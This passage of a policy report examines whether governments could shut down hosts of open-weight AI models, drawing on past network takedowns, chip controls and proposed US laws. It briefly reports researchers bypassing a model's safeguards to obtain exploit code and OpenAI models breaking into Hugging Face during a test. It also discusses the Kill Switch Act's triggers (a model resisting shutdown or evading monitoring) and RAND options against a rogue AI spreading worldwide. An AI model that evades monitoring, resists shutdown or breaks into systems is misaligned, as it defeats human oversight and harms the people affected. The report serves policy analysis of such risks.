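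VeriLLM and the draft framework by Wang and colleagues avoid identity checks by requiring a deposit for every name. Deposits make a Sybil attack more expensive, but a government or a large company could probably still afford one, while some honest volunteers couldn't afford the deposit. VeriLLM also relies on a "logically centralised" scheduler. Anyone can verify that the scheduler chose hosts fairly, but if it stopped, nothing would assign the work.

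If 40 per cent of the hosts on a network lie and a user can't check their work, the user needs to pick 235 hosts at random to be nearly sure that most of them are honest. A user who already knows an honest host needs only that one. Most people will therefore prefer a company with a reputation, but these are also the hosts that a government can most easily find and order to stop.

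## What happened when other distributed networks were shut down

There is no record of anyone trying to stop every host of an open-weight model at once. The nearest evidence comes from other networks that suddenly lost many machines, or something those machines relied on, and from AI models that someone tried to withdraw. Most of these networks and models came back in some form, one within days and another after ten months.

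| Case | Who acted | What the hosts shared | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster, music sharing, 2001 | A US court | The company's index of songs | For good, but other networks took over |
| Gameover Zeus, criminal network, 2014 | Authorities in more than ten countries | A way of receiving commands | The original network never recovered |
| Emotet, criminal network, 2021 | Authorities in eight countries | Several hundred control servers | Ten months |
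| Bitcoin mining in China, 2021 | The Chinese government | A country | About six months worldwide |
| Solana, a blockchain, 2022 | The hosting company Hetzner | A hosting company | A few days for most hosts |
| LLaMA, leaked AI model, 2023 | Meta, its developer | Download links | Hardly any effect |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, AI model, 2024 | Runway, its publisher | The original download page | Days |
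| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, closed AI models, 2026 | The US government and Anthropic | One operator | 18 days |

### Cutting off what the machines relied on

Napster, which opened in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers, but the company's servers kept the index of who had which song. Record companies sued, a US court ordered Napster to keep copyrighted songs off the service, and in July 2001 the company shut it down. The measurement firm Jupiter Media Metrix had counted about 26 million users that February. Their computers still held the songs, but nobody could search them without the index.

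Other networks soon took over. Gnutella, whose hosts Blake and Rodrigues measured in 2003, had no central index. Instead, each computer passed searches on to its neighbours. An AOL subsidiary released the first Gnutella program in March 2000. AOL withdrew it within about a day, but people already had copies, and other programmers worked out how to write compatible software. Since there was no index to close, record companies sued the businesses that made the programs. In 2010 a US court ordered the makers of LimeWire, the best-known Gnutella program, to stop distributing and supporting it, but other programs could still use the network.

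Music fans needed a network like Napster more than the users of a model do. Each fan wanted songs that were scattered across thousands of other people's computers, so the service ended when Napster's index shut down and they could no longer find them. Someone who already runs Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep using it without finding another copy. For everyone else, recovery would be harder than it was for music, because hardly any home computers can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, while any of them can play a song.

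Criminal networks are a harder test because their operators expect the police to come after them. A botnet is a group of computers that criminals have infected and control without the owners' knowledge. The botnet Gameover Zeus, which stole banking passwords, had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers, according to estimates in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. Its network was peer-to-peer, meaning that infected computers got their commands from one another. In 2014 the department obtained court orders that let it redirect the infected computers' requests for commands to substitute servers.

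About six weeks later, the U.S. Department of Justice reported in *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were communicating only with the substitute server. The criminals had therefore lost control of almost the whole network, although most of the computers still carried the malware. The number of infected computers fell by 31 per cent, from 200,407 in June to 137,863 on 7 July, according to the department's counts in CRN's *DOJ*. A new variant appeared that July, but its operators had to start infecting computers all over again.

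Emotet's operators sold other criminals access to infected computers. In January 2021 authorities took over its servers and redirected the victims' machines, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The takedown held until 15 November, when *Emotet Returns* (Duncan, 2021) recorded new infected emails. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that the gang had set up new control servers and was relying on another gang, TrickBot, for its first infected machines. The new network seemed small at first.

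It is hard to tell from two cases why one takedown held and the other didn't. In both, some of the people and the software survived. TrickBot's help may have made the difference, because it supplied Emotet's operators with machines they would otherwise have had to find one by one. That would fit the earlier churn calculations, in which removing every host achieves little if new ones keep arriving.

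Neither method would work against a host with a complete copy of a model. An infected computer waits for commands, so whoever sends them controls it, but a host of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs no instructions from anyone except its users. The police also had the support of the infected computers' owners. People who host a model installed it on purpose, and many would presumably want to keep it.

### Removing the machines themselves

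Bitcoin miners are machines that compete to earn coins by adding transactions to a shared ledger. China banned mining in June 2021, and the network's total computing power fell by 38 per cent that month (Rauchs, *Geographic shift*, 2021). This was roughly China's share before the crackdown, which suggests that Chinese miners stopped at about the same time.

The rest of the world made up for the loss of Chinese mining in about half a year. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) puts the network's low point at 57 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021 (an exahash is a billion billion guesses at the puzzle that miners compete to solve). By 21 December the rate had risen to 194, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248. Between the end of April and the end of August 2021, the American share of global mining rose from 16.8 to 35.4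 per cent, and Kazakhstan's rose from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent. Rauchs's *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (2021) reports that China's share was already declining sharply before the crackdown.

Kazakhstan proved unreliable for the miners who had moved there. Power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown interrupted mining, the government raised taxes on it, and by January 2022 the country's share of mining had fallen to 13.2 per cent.

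What happened inside China is less clear. CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) reports that China's reported share of mining fell from 34.3 per cent in June to zero in July and August, then rose to 22.3 per cent in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have built so much hidden capacity in one month. It thinks many kept working through the summer but made their machines appear to be in other countries, and stopped disguising their location once they felt safer.

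So the reported zero was probably never true. The 38 per cent fall in the network's total computing power is better evidence, because that total doesn't depend on where miners say they are. The fall shows that a large part of the network did stop in June. A government that ordered a shutdown of AI hosts would have no such total to check. It could count the hosts that disappeared from public view, but it couldn't tell how many of them were still running.

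Bitcoin mining continues in China even though the country's ban is still in force. Bitcoin News cites an estimate that China had about 14 per cent of the world's mining power in late 2025, when the total exceeded 1,100 exahashes per second. That is roughly 155 exahashes per second, well above what China had in the month of the ban. Newer machines are much faster, however, so China may not have more machines than it did then.

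Bitcoin's recovery probably makes the prospects for an AI model look better than they are. When miners leave, the software makes the mining puzzle easier, so after a few slow weeks the remaining miners can process as many transactions as before. An AI service that loses 38 per cent of its GPUs loses 38 per cent of its capacity, and users will notice if the service was busy.

Owners of AI hardware also have different incentives from Bitcoin miners. A Bitcoin mining machine can't do much else, so in 2021 its owner had to move it, hide it or lose most of its value. A machine with eight B300s can run a different model the next day. If one country banned Kimi K3.1 Pro, most commercial operators there would surely switch to another model instead of shipping their machines abroad. The lost capacity would therefore probably not reappear elsewhere the way Bitcoin mining did, unless customers in other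 countries were willing to pay for new machines.

The Solana case is closer to a shutdown through a cloud company. Solana is a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly. Its validators check transactions and vote on them, with each vote weighted by stake, the coins people have placed behind that validator. In early November 2022 the German company Hetzner blocked the validators on its servers. ForkLog's *Hetzner blocks access to Solana node servers* cites an estimate that Hetzner hosted 40 per cent of Solana's validators. Hetzner's terms already prohibited this use, according to The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access*, but many operators had rented servers there anyway.

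The Solana Foundation (2023) reports that more than 1,000 validators with about 20 per cent of the stake went offline within hours. The network kept running. Nearly all the validators were back within days at other data centres, and almost all of the stake had returned within weeks.

Solana came closer to halting than this suggests. It halts if validators with a third of the stake stop voting. Hetzner hosted 40 per cent of the validators, but they were smaller than average and held only about 20 per cent of the stake. If they had been of average size, the network would have halted. In March 2023 the Solana Foundation calculated that at least 31 validators, or only three data centres, would have to collude to halt it.

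The Solana Foundation now gives its own stake only to validators whose hosting company hosts at most 25 per cent of all stake and whose data centre hosts at most 15 per cent. Two companies at the limit could still stop the network together. Shared software is also a risk. In February 2023 the network performed so badly that validators had to restart it, and the Foundation thought more varied software might have prevented or shortened the problem.

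A model's hosts are more resilient than Solana's validators in one respect, because they don't share a ledger or need one another's votes. But the validators' quick return depended on finding new servers. A thousand displaced hosts of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need 8,000 B300 chips, and the companies that own such chips may have few to spare.

Hetzner also acted alone, so its former customers could rent from its competitors. A government order would probably apply to those competitors too. The speed of Solana's recovery is therefore good evidence about what happens when one company stops hosting a network, but weak evidence about a coordinated shutdown.

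### Model weights that leaked or disappeared

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted a BitTorrent link to them on the message board 4chan. In BitTorrent, everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that carried the weights or helped people get them, and some pages disappeared.

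Copies of Meta's first Llama models remained available, and within weeks programmers had the smallest one running on ordinary laptops. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially, which removed most of the reason to pursue the originals.

That same spring, researchers at Stanford University trained a chatbot called Alpaca from the smallest LLaMA model and put it online. They closed the public demonstration about a week later because it was expensive to run and its filters were inadequate. They left the training data and code available, so anyone who had LLaMA could still make a very similar chatbot at home.

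In August 2024, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes images from written descriptions, from Hugging Face, almost two years after publishing it. Runway gave no public reason. Other people had copies, and one soon appeared on Hugging Face under a different account. Programs that downloaded the model from its original address stopped working until somebody changed the address, but those with a copy on disk kept working.

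Both cases support the view that nobody can recall a released model's file. They provide much less evidence about hosts that run the models. Meta's notices were about distributing LLaMA, and neither company tried to stop people from running these models. Cost was also not a problem in either case, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits on a gaming graphics card and the smallest LLaMA takes up less than 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, compared with 1.4 terabytes for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

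### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Closed models can disappear much more completely. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Customers took up Fable quickly. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) counted 22 requests to Fable for every 100 to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 during Fable's first four days on a service that routes requests from business software to AI models.

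Amazon researchers had meanwhile found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June it ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models remained available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time.

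The two sides disagreed about whether the flaw justified the shutdown. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the company had refused to fix it. According to InfoQ (2026), he also wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return as soon as possible. Krikorian points out that nothing public shows who was right. Over the following weekend, more than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless.

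Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos for some American organisations, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and then on the big cloud platforms.

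The models had been available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic itself, and one letter ended access through all four. Having several cloud companies offer the models did not keep them available, because a single operator controlled them.

The suspension may have removed less than it seemed to. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which had an open-weight version for programmers released that same week. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, which covers only the reported technique, not everything Mythos could do. But Britain's AI Security Institute had also found little difference on a simulated multi-step attack between an early version of Mythos, which succeeded in three of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two.

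### Whether users moved to open models

Many people at the time thought the suspension had increased demand for open models. Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) quotes experts who believed that the restrictions on American models had increased demand for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, four days after the order. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music company and had relied on Fable, told Dawn that the episode made open models look like a real alternative. Use of open models did grow in June, but the usage figures suggest that the suspension contributed less to that growth than these accounts imply.

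The most detailed figures are in *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned study of traffic on OpenRouter. Anthropic's share of tokens fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of Fable's release to 17.6 per cent in the last full week of June. Over the same period, GLM-5.2's share rose from zero to 6.7 per cent. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM-5.2 took most of the share Anthropic lost.

Its own numbers leave room for doubt. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by only 0.32 trillion tokens, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion, while GLM-5.2 gained about 2.1 trillion. Even if every lost token had gone to GLM-5.2, that would explain only about 15 per cent of the new model's traffic. Anthropic might have grown without the order, but if it had kept its 20.7 per cent share as OpenRouter's total rose, it would have had about a trillion more tokens, still less than half of GLM-5.2's gain.

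The timing also suggests that the new model caused the jump in traffic. Z.ai's older GLM-5.1 had been getting about 63 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter. On the three days after the suspension it got 42, 36 and 50 billion. Traffic jumped only on 16 June, when GLM-5.2 became available through an API. If users would have taken any open model, GLM-5.1 should have gained some of them on the Monday. Most of Fable's users probably went back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using a week earlier.

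The suspension looks even less important over a longer period. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter dropped from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June. In *Quantitative Analysis*, the three companies' shares already add up to 33 per cent in the first week of June, before Fable was released. Vercel found that open-weight models' share of tokens on its service rose from 11 per cent in April to 29 per cent in June. Most of that was DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese model family, and open-weight models accounted for less than 4 per cent of spending. Anthropic's share of spending was 61 per cent in June, down from 65 per cent in May but about the same as in April.

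This doesn't rule out an effect on users' plans. A company that decided in June to stop depending on a single American supplier might take months to do so, and a business that moved to its own machines would no longer appear in OpenRouter's or Vercel's statistics.

The users counted in those statistics had mostly moved from one company's servers to another's. Vercel's 29 per cent counts only tokens from four Chinese developers that serve their own models. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*, or about 370 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so few customers could have run it themselves. If Z.ai had closed its service, most customers would have needed another host. Other companies could host GLM-5.2 because its weights were public, but nobody could do the same for Fable.

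## Policy options for restricting hosting

A government can stop a model most easily before its developer publishes the weights, while a single company holds them. After that, it has to act on the sites that distribute the weights, the companies that run the model or the chips it runs on, all of which are more scattered.

| Option | What it changes | Law or proposal, early December 2026 | Main cost |
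|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and staged release | Whether outside hosts can exist at all | Voluntary in the US; partly law in the EU | Delay, and fewer open models |
| Duties on model repositories | Arrivals of new hosts | Proposal | Checking a vast number of uploads |
| Export controls on weights | Arrivals of new hosts abroad | US rule exempts published weights; China is considering controls | Lost foreign users |
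| Duties on cloud companies | The chance that one order removes a whole failure domain | Mostly contracts; one US bill | Less privacy for customers |
| Bans on commercial use | Number of hosts and total capacity | Proposal | Dearer AI for law-abiding companies |
| Chip controls and monitored data centres | Hardware, and the number of failure domains | Export controls on chips are law; most of the rest is proposal | Inspections, and more concentrated computing |
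| Emergency measures | Networks and hardware | Studies only | Possibly catastrophic |

### Before the weights are public

In the United States, testing before release is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to join a programme that measures advanced models' hacking abilities, with access up to 30 days before wider release, according to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei and Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, want testing to be mandatory.

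Some developers already stage their releases. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. Moonshot left a similar gap for K3.1 Pro. Testers could use those eleven or twelve days to look for serious problems, but neither gap is long enough for a 30-day test. Moonshot would lose some of its lead over rivals if it waited three weeks longer, but customers could use the model through the company's own service in the meantime.

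The US government can't make a Beijing company wait to release a model, so MacCarthy proposes making compliance a condition of selling in the American market. This would give Moonshot a commercial reason to cooperate, but it wouldn't prevent the company from publishing a model that fails the test. Testers also have to allow for changes made after release, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it and remove its safeguards.

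Mandatory testing need not lead to a general ban. In Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says developers should have to reduce the foreseeable risks of their ordinary use to an acceptable level. An article in Just Security similarly recommends choosing how to release each model based on its risks.

The US Constitution may bar the government from forbidding publication of model weights at all. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. In American law, these protections usually include precise criteria and prompt court review, and Anthropic received neither in June.

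The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must test it and reduce the risks, even if the weights are open. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, the Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

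Withdrawal could stop a developer from offering the weights in Europe. Recall is much harder. For AI systems, the Act defines it as getting the system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot do any of these to a copy on someone else's machine. The request also goes to the developer, not to the hosts. The power is therefore most effective during a staged release, and after publication it mostly limits the number of new users.

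### Where people get the weights

Most would-be hosts download weights from a few repositories, so enforcing a requirement that those sites refuse dangerous models would cost less than searching for hosts. In the United States, such a requirement has only been proposed.

The value of a hosting restriction depends on how quickly it takes effect. gpt-oss-120b has 3 million downloads a month, or about 4,200 an hour. If one download in a hundred creates a lasting copy, removing a model this popular an hour after publication would leave about 40 copies, and removing it after a day would leave about 1,000. Requiring hosts to check models before listing them could prevent those copies, while requiring them to remove models on request would mainly inconvenience later hosts.

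People can also share model files without a repository, as they did with LLaMA. Many potential hosts would give up if they had to search for the file, but even deterring nine in ten of them may leave several hosts running, as the churn calculations showed.

Repositories would also have to check many modified models. Roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to National Law Review. An order against one popular Qwen model could therefore affect many uploads, most of them presumably harmless.

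US export law mostly does not restrict published model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it excluded any model that the developer had published, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. The government does not enforce the rule, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). The exclusion makes more sense as trade law than as safety policy. Requiring an export licence for a file that anyone can download would achieve very little, but the exclusion exempts the models that nobody can recall.

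For the June suspension, the department used a different power, a letter informing one company that it needed a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented. The department had earlier taken the view that remote access was not an export. An essay for the Harvard Law Review blog treats it as unsettled whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply.

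If courts allowed it, the government might try to require licenses for American companies that serve open-weight models to foreigners, although those companies could argue that a published model is exempt. Khawam presumably thinks export controls could still apply to hosted access and chips after a model file is public.

According to the article in Just Security, export controls on open models would be porous and would reduce American influence. According to another Just Security article, export controls in general may buy time but probably cannot decide who leads in AI once developers everywhere are adapting open models. Controls on American exports also do not keep Kimi K3.1 Pro out of the United States.

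China could achieve much more with an export control, because most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and the government could stop them before they publish. In July 2026, regulators led by the commerce ministry were reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on sending weights and training data abroad, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. In October, the government surprised the industry by proposing new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the outflow, not that it is about to. Moonshot still published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November.

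In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and a Chinese regulation on generative AI gives equal emphasis to development and security. If China did stop open releases, existing hosts would keep the models they have but would not get new ones. Thorbecke expects that loss to be devastating for foreign start-ups and research institutions that rely on Chinese models.

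### Companies that run the model

A legal duty on cloud companies to stop hosting a named model would raise q, the chance that an order removes a whole failure domain. In the earlier example of four cloud companies, where an order had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one, the ceiling on availability was 34 per cent. If a duty with rehearsed procedures raised that chance to 99 per cent, the ceiling would fall to 4 per cent.

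With a fifth cloud company in a country that has only a 20 per cent chance of cooperating, the ceiling is 87 per cent without the duty and 81 per cent with it. Persuading the fifth country to cooperate would therefore achieve far more than stricter rules for the other four, which supports MacCarthy's emphasis on an agreement with China.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but argues that the companies providing access to models are often best placed to act. That argument supports imposing duties on hosts more than it supports restricting the weights.

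The main drawback of requiring cloud companies to check which models their customers run is the loss of privacy. A cloud company knows that a customer has rented eight GPUs, but it may not know which model the customer is running. To find out, it would have to inspect the customer's files or take the customer's word, and a hospital or bank would have good reason to object to inspection. A narrower duty could cover only services open to the public, since officials can usually tell which model such a service runs by reading its price list. This duty would miss private replicas, but so would most shutdown orders aimed at large-scale use.

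A ban on commercial use would go further, by making it unlawful for companies to sell access to a model or use it in their business. This would remove capacity quickly, because the companies with the most machines are the easiest to identify. It would be expensive for customers, since Chinese models accounted for roughly 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2026, by National Law Review's figures. Amodei's objection that criminals would ignore a ban still applies, as does the reply that many casual misusers depend on companies that would obey it.

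Sanctions could have a similar effect even if they did not mention hosting. In July, a White House official said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly used American models to build Kimi K3 through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Shepard and Eastland report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that do this.

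If sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Moonshot, the largest American hosts of K3.1 Pro would probably have to stop hosting it, because its licence requires them to have an agreement with the company. Small hosts need no agreement, so they might continue. But sanctions of this kind punish developers for how they trained a model, so they would not cover a dangerous model that had been trained honestly.

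### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

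The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users and shut a system down. They would have 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, and companies that disobeyed would face fines of up to $20 million a day. Such an order could end a model's service, but the company would have to preserve the weights.

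A company is covered only if it operates the technology, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The technology counts only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices.

Few hosts of an open-weight model would reach the revenue threshold. At SemiAnalysis' prices, renting the 6,250 GPUs in the earlier example of a service for five million people would cost $124 million to $164 million a year. The operator would have to take in three or four times its rental bill before the law applied. If ten companies split the same traffic, each could charge a far larger multiple of its own rental bill and still fall below the threshold.

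Kimi K3 might also have cost too little to train to meet a $100 million threshold. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3's 104 billion active weights on 30 trillion tokens, the run took about 1.9 × 10^25 operations. GPUs that each sustained 10^15 operations a second would need 5.2 million hours, at a cost of $12 million to $16 million. Experiments and later stages of training could multiply this several times, but the total might well stay under $100 million. The same run would be almost twice the EU's computing threshold but less than a fifth of the one in the unenforced US export rule. A threshold based on cost will also miss more models as computing gets cheaper.

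The bill exempts anyone who runs a system, or offers it to others, only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A university running a model for forty researchers would be exempt, as would unpaid volunteers. The exemption hardly matters at present, because neither would meet the bill's $500 million revenue threshold. It would matter if a later rule lowered that threshold, since these hosts are the most likely to outlast a shutdown of commercial services.

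Rep. Ted Lieu said in August that the bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models, according to his office. He called them a difficult problem because people change them after downloading them, and the developers can't fix those copies. He didn't rule out adding them to the alert system later.

The bill does not explicitly exclude open-weight models, and a covered company need not have developed the model it runs. A cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting one expensive open-weight model would therefore seem to be covered. The Secretary would also have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that, taking into account how developers make weights available. The text doesn't specify how this factor should change the definitions, so a Secretary could use it either to exempt open-weight models or to include them. Lieu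 is surely right about people who download a model for themselves, but perhaps not about the largest hosts.

A test based on the previous calendar year's revenue is awkward for new models. If it applies to each model separately, the law could not cover a model launched in June until the following January. It would not have covered Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after the model's release. Applying the test to all of a company's AI products together would avoid this delay.

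The emergency power can also be used only after an incident. Qualifying incidents include interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system, unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and loss of control. The bill defines loss of control broadly enough to include a model that pursues an unintended goal by disobeying its operator in a high-stakes setting, even if nobody is hurt. Incidents during structured tests don't count. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted the legislation. The bill probably wouldn't have authorised the June order against Anthropic either, because that order followed a report of a weakness, not an incident.

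A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The proposal would give Krikorian some of what he asked for after the June suspension, including a stated trigger and a route of appeal, but the independent check would come only after the shutdown.

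The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, deals with oversight of frontier developers and is less directly related to hosting. As introduced, it would stop states from adding substantive obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, released an outline of a revision that would let more protective state laws stand, but the revised text had not appeared a week later.

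Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems, and others with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. The article objects that this would criminalize AI that already exists. If the ban extended to running a covered system, even a university's private replica would be illegal, whereas a rule based on a revenue threshold would not reach it. Enforcing the ban against private hosts might be difficult.

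### Chips and monitored data centres

Hardware controls are the only option that could limit hosts whose operators already have the weights. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis describe more ambitious measures, in which governments would track chips from the factory, verify their locations and gather them into data centres that inspectors can monitor.

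A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. The method can show that a chip has left the country it was sold to, but not what it is computing, and it doesn't work on chips without this feature.

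Chip tracking has to be far more complete to limit inference than to limit training. In the earlier example of a million chips, 1 per cent were enough for 1,250 hosts. To leave fewer than ten possible hosts, a government would have to account for more than 99.992 per cent of the chips. No country is likely to manage that for chips it has already sold.

If consolidation moved 1,250 separately owned hosts into five monitored buildings, five orders would be enough to stop them all. Barnett's doubts about small clusters apply here, because a treaty that covered only clusters of a hundred chips or more would miss an eight-chip host. Lowering the limit to eight would bring in many ordinary businesses and laboratories. Governments would also have to let inspectors near military computing. A fault or an attack at one of the five buildings would interrupt a great deal of unrelated work.

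Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that developers can adapt to a chip shortage by making their models more efficient, as DeepSeek did. This objection is stronger for training than for hosting the largest models, which must fit in fast memory no matter how little computation they need. The objection will get stronger over a few years, because a model that fits on a gaming card may by then do what K3.1 Pro does now, and no one proposes requiring all gaming cards to be kept in monitored buildings.

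Amodei also supports strong chip controls, though mainly to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments. Fewer chips in China would mean fewer possible hosts there, and a larger share of the world's hosts would be in countries that might comply with an American shutdown request. The controls could therefore make a shutdown easier, though they weren't designed for that.

### Emergency measures

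The most extreme options are for an AI that has already spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of government. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. The electromagnetic pulse can reach 50,000 volts per metre on the ground, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and ruin small components. But a windowless metal building cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

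The only way to find out how much equipment nuclear electromagnetic pulses would disable is to try it. The pulses could wreck the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but the shutdown would probably be incomplete. Twelve organisations run the root servers of DNS, the internet's address book, and nine of them are based in the United States. If all the root servers stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired. A capable AI could presumably keep using the internet through numerical addresses, which don't require DNS lookups.

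Asking the big backbone networks to withdraw their routes would be more effective, but most of them are probably outside the United States. Physical disconnection would involve more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer considers complete disconnection impossible in any useful time.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to coordinate its removal without the internet. For an ordinary open-weight model, a shutdown would cut off public access and prevent new hosts from downloading the weights, but a company running the model on its own premises could continue to use it.

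Vermeer's third option is to release other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the AI needs, while another kind of program would look for the AI and delete it. Nobody has built such tools for this purpose, and they might also escape control.

Vermeer finds none of the three reliable and concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis and put most of their effort into prevention. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but considers them preferable when the authorities know where the AI is. Using such measures therefore depends on identifying the hosts.

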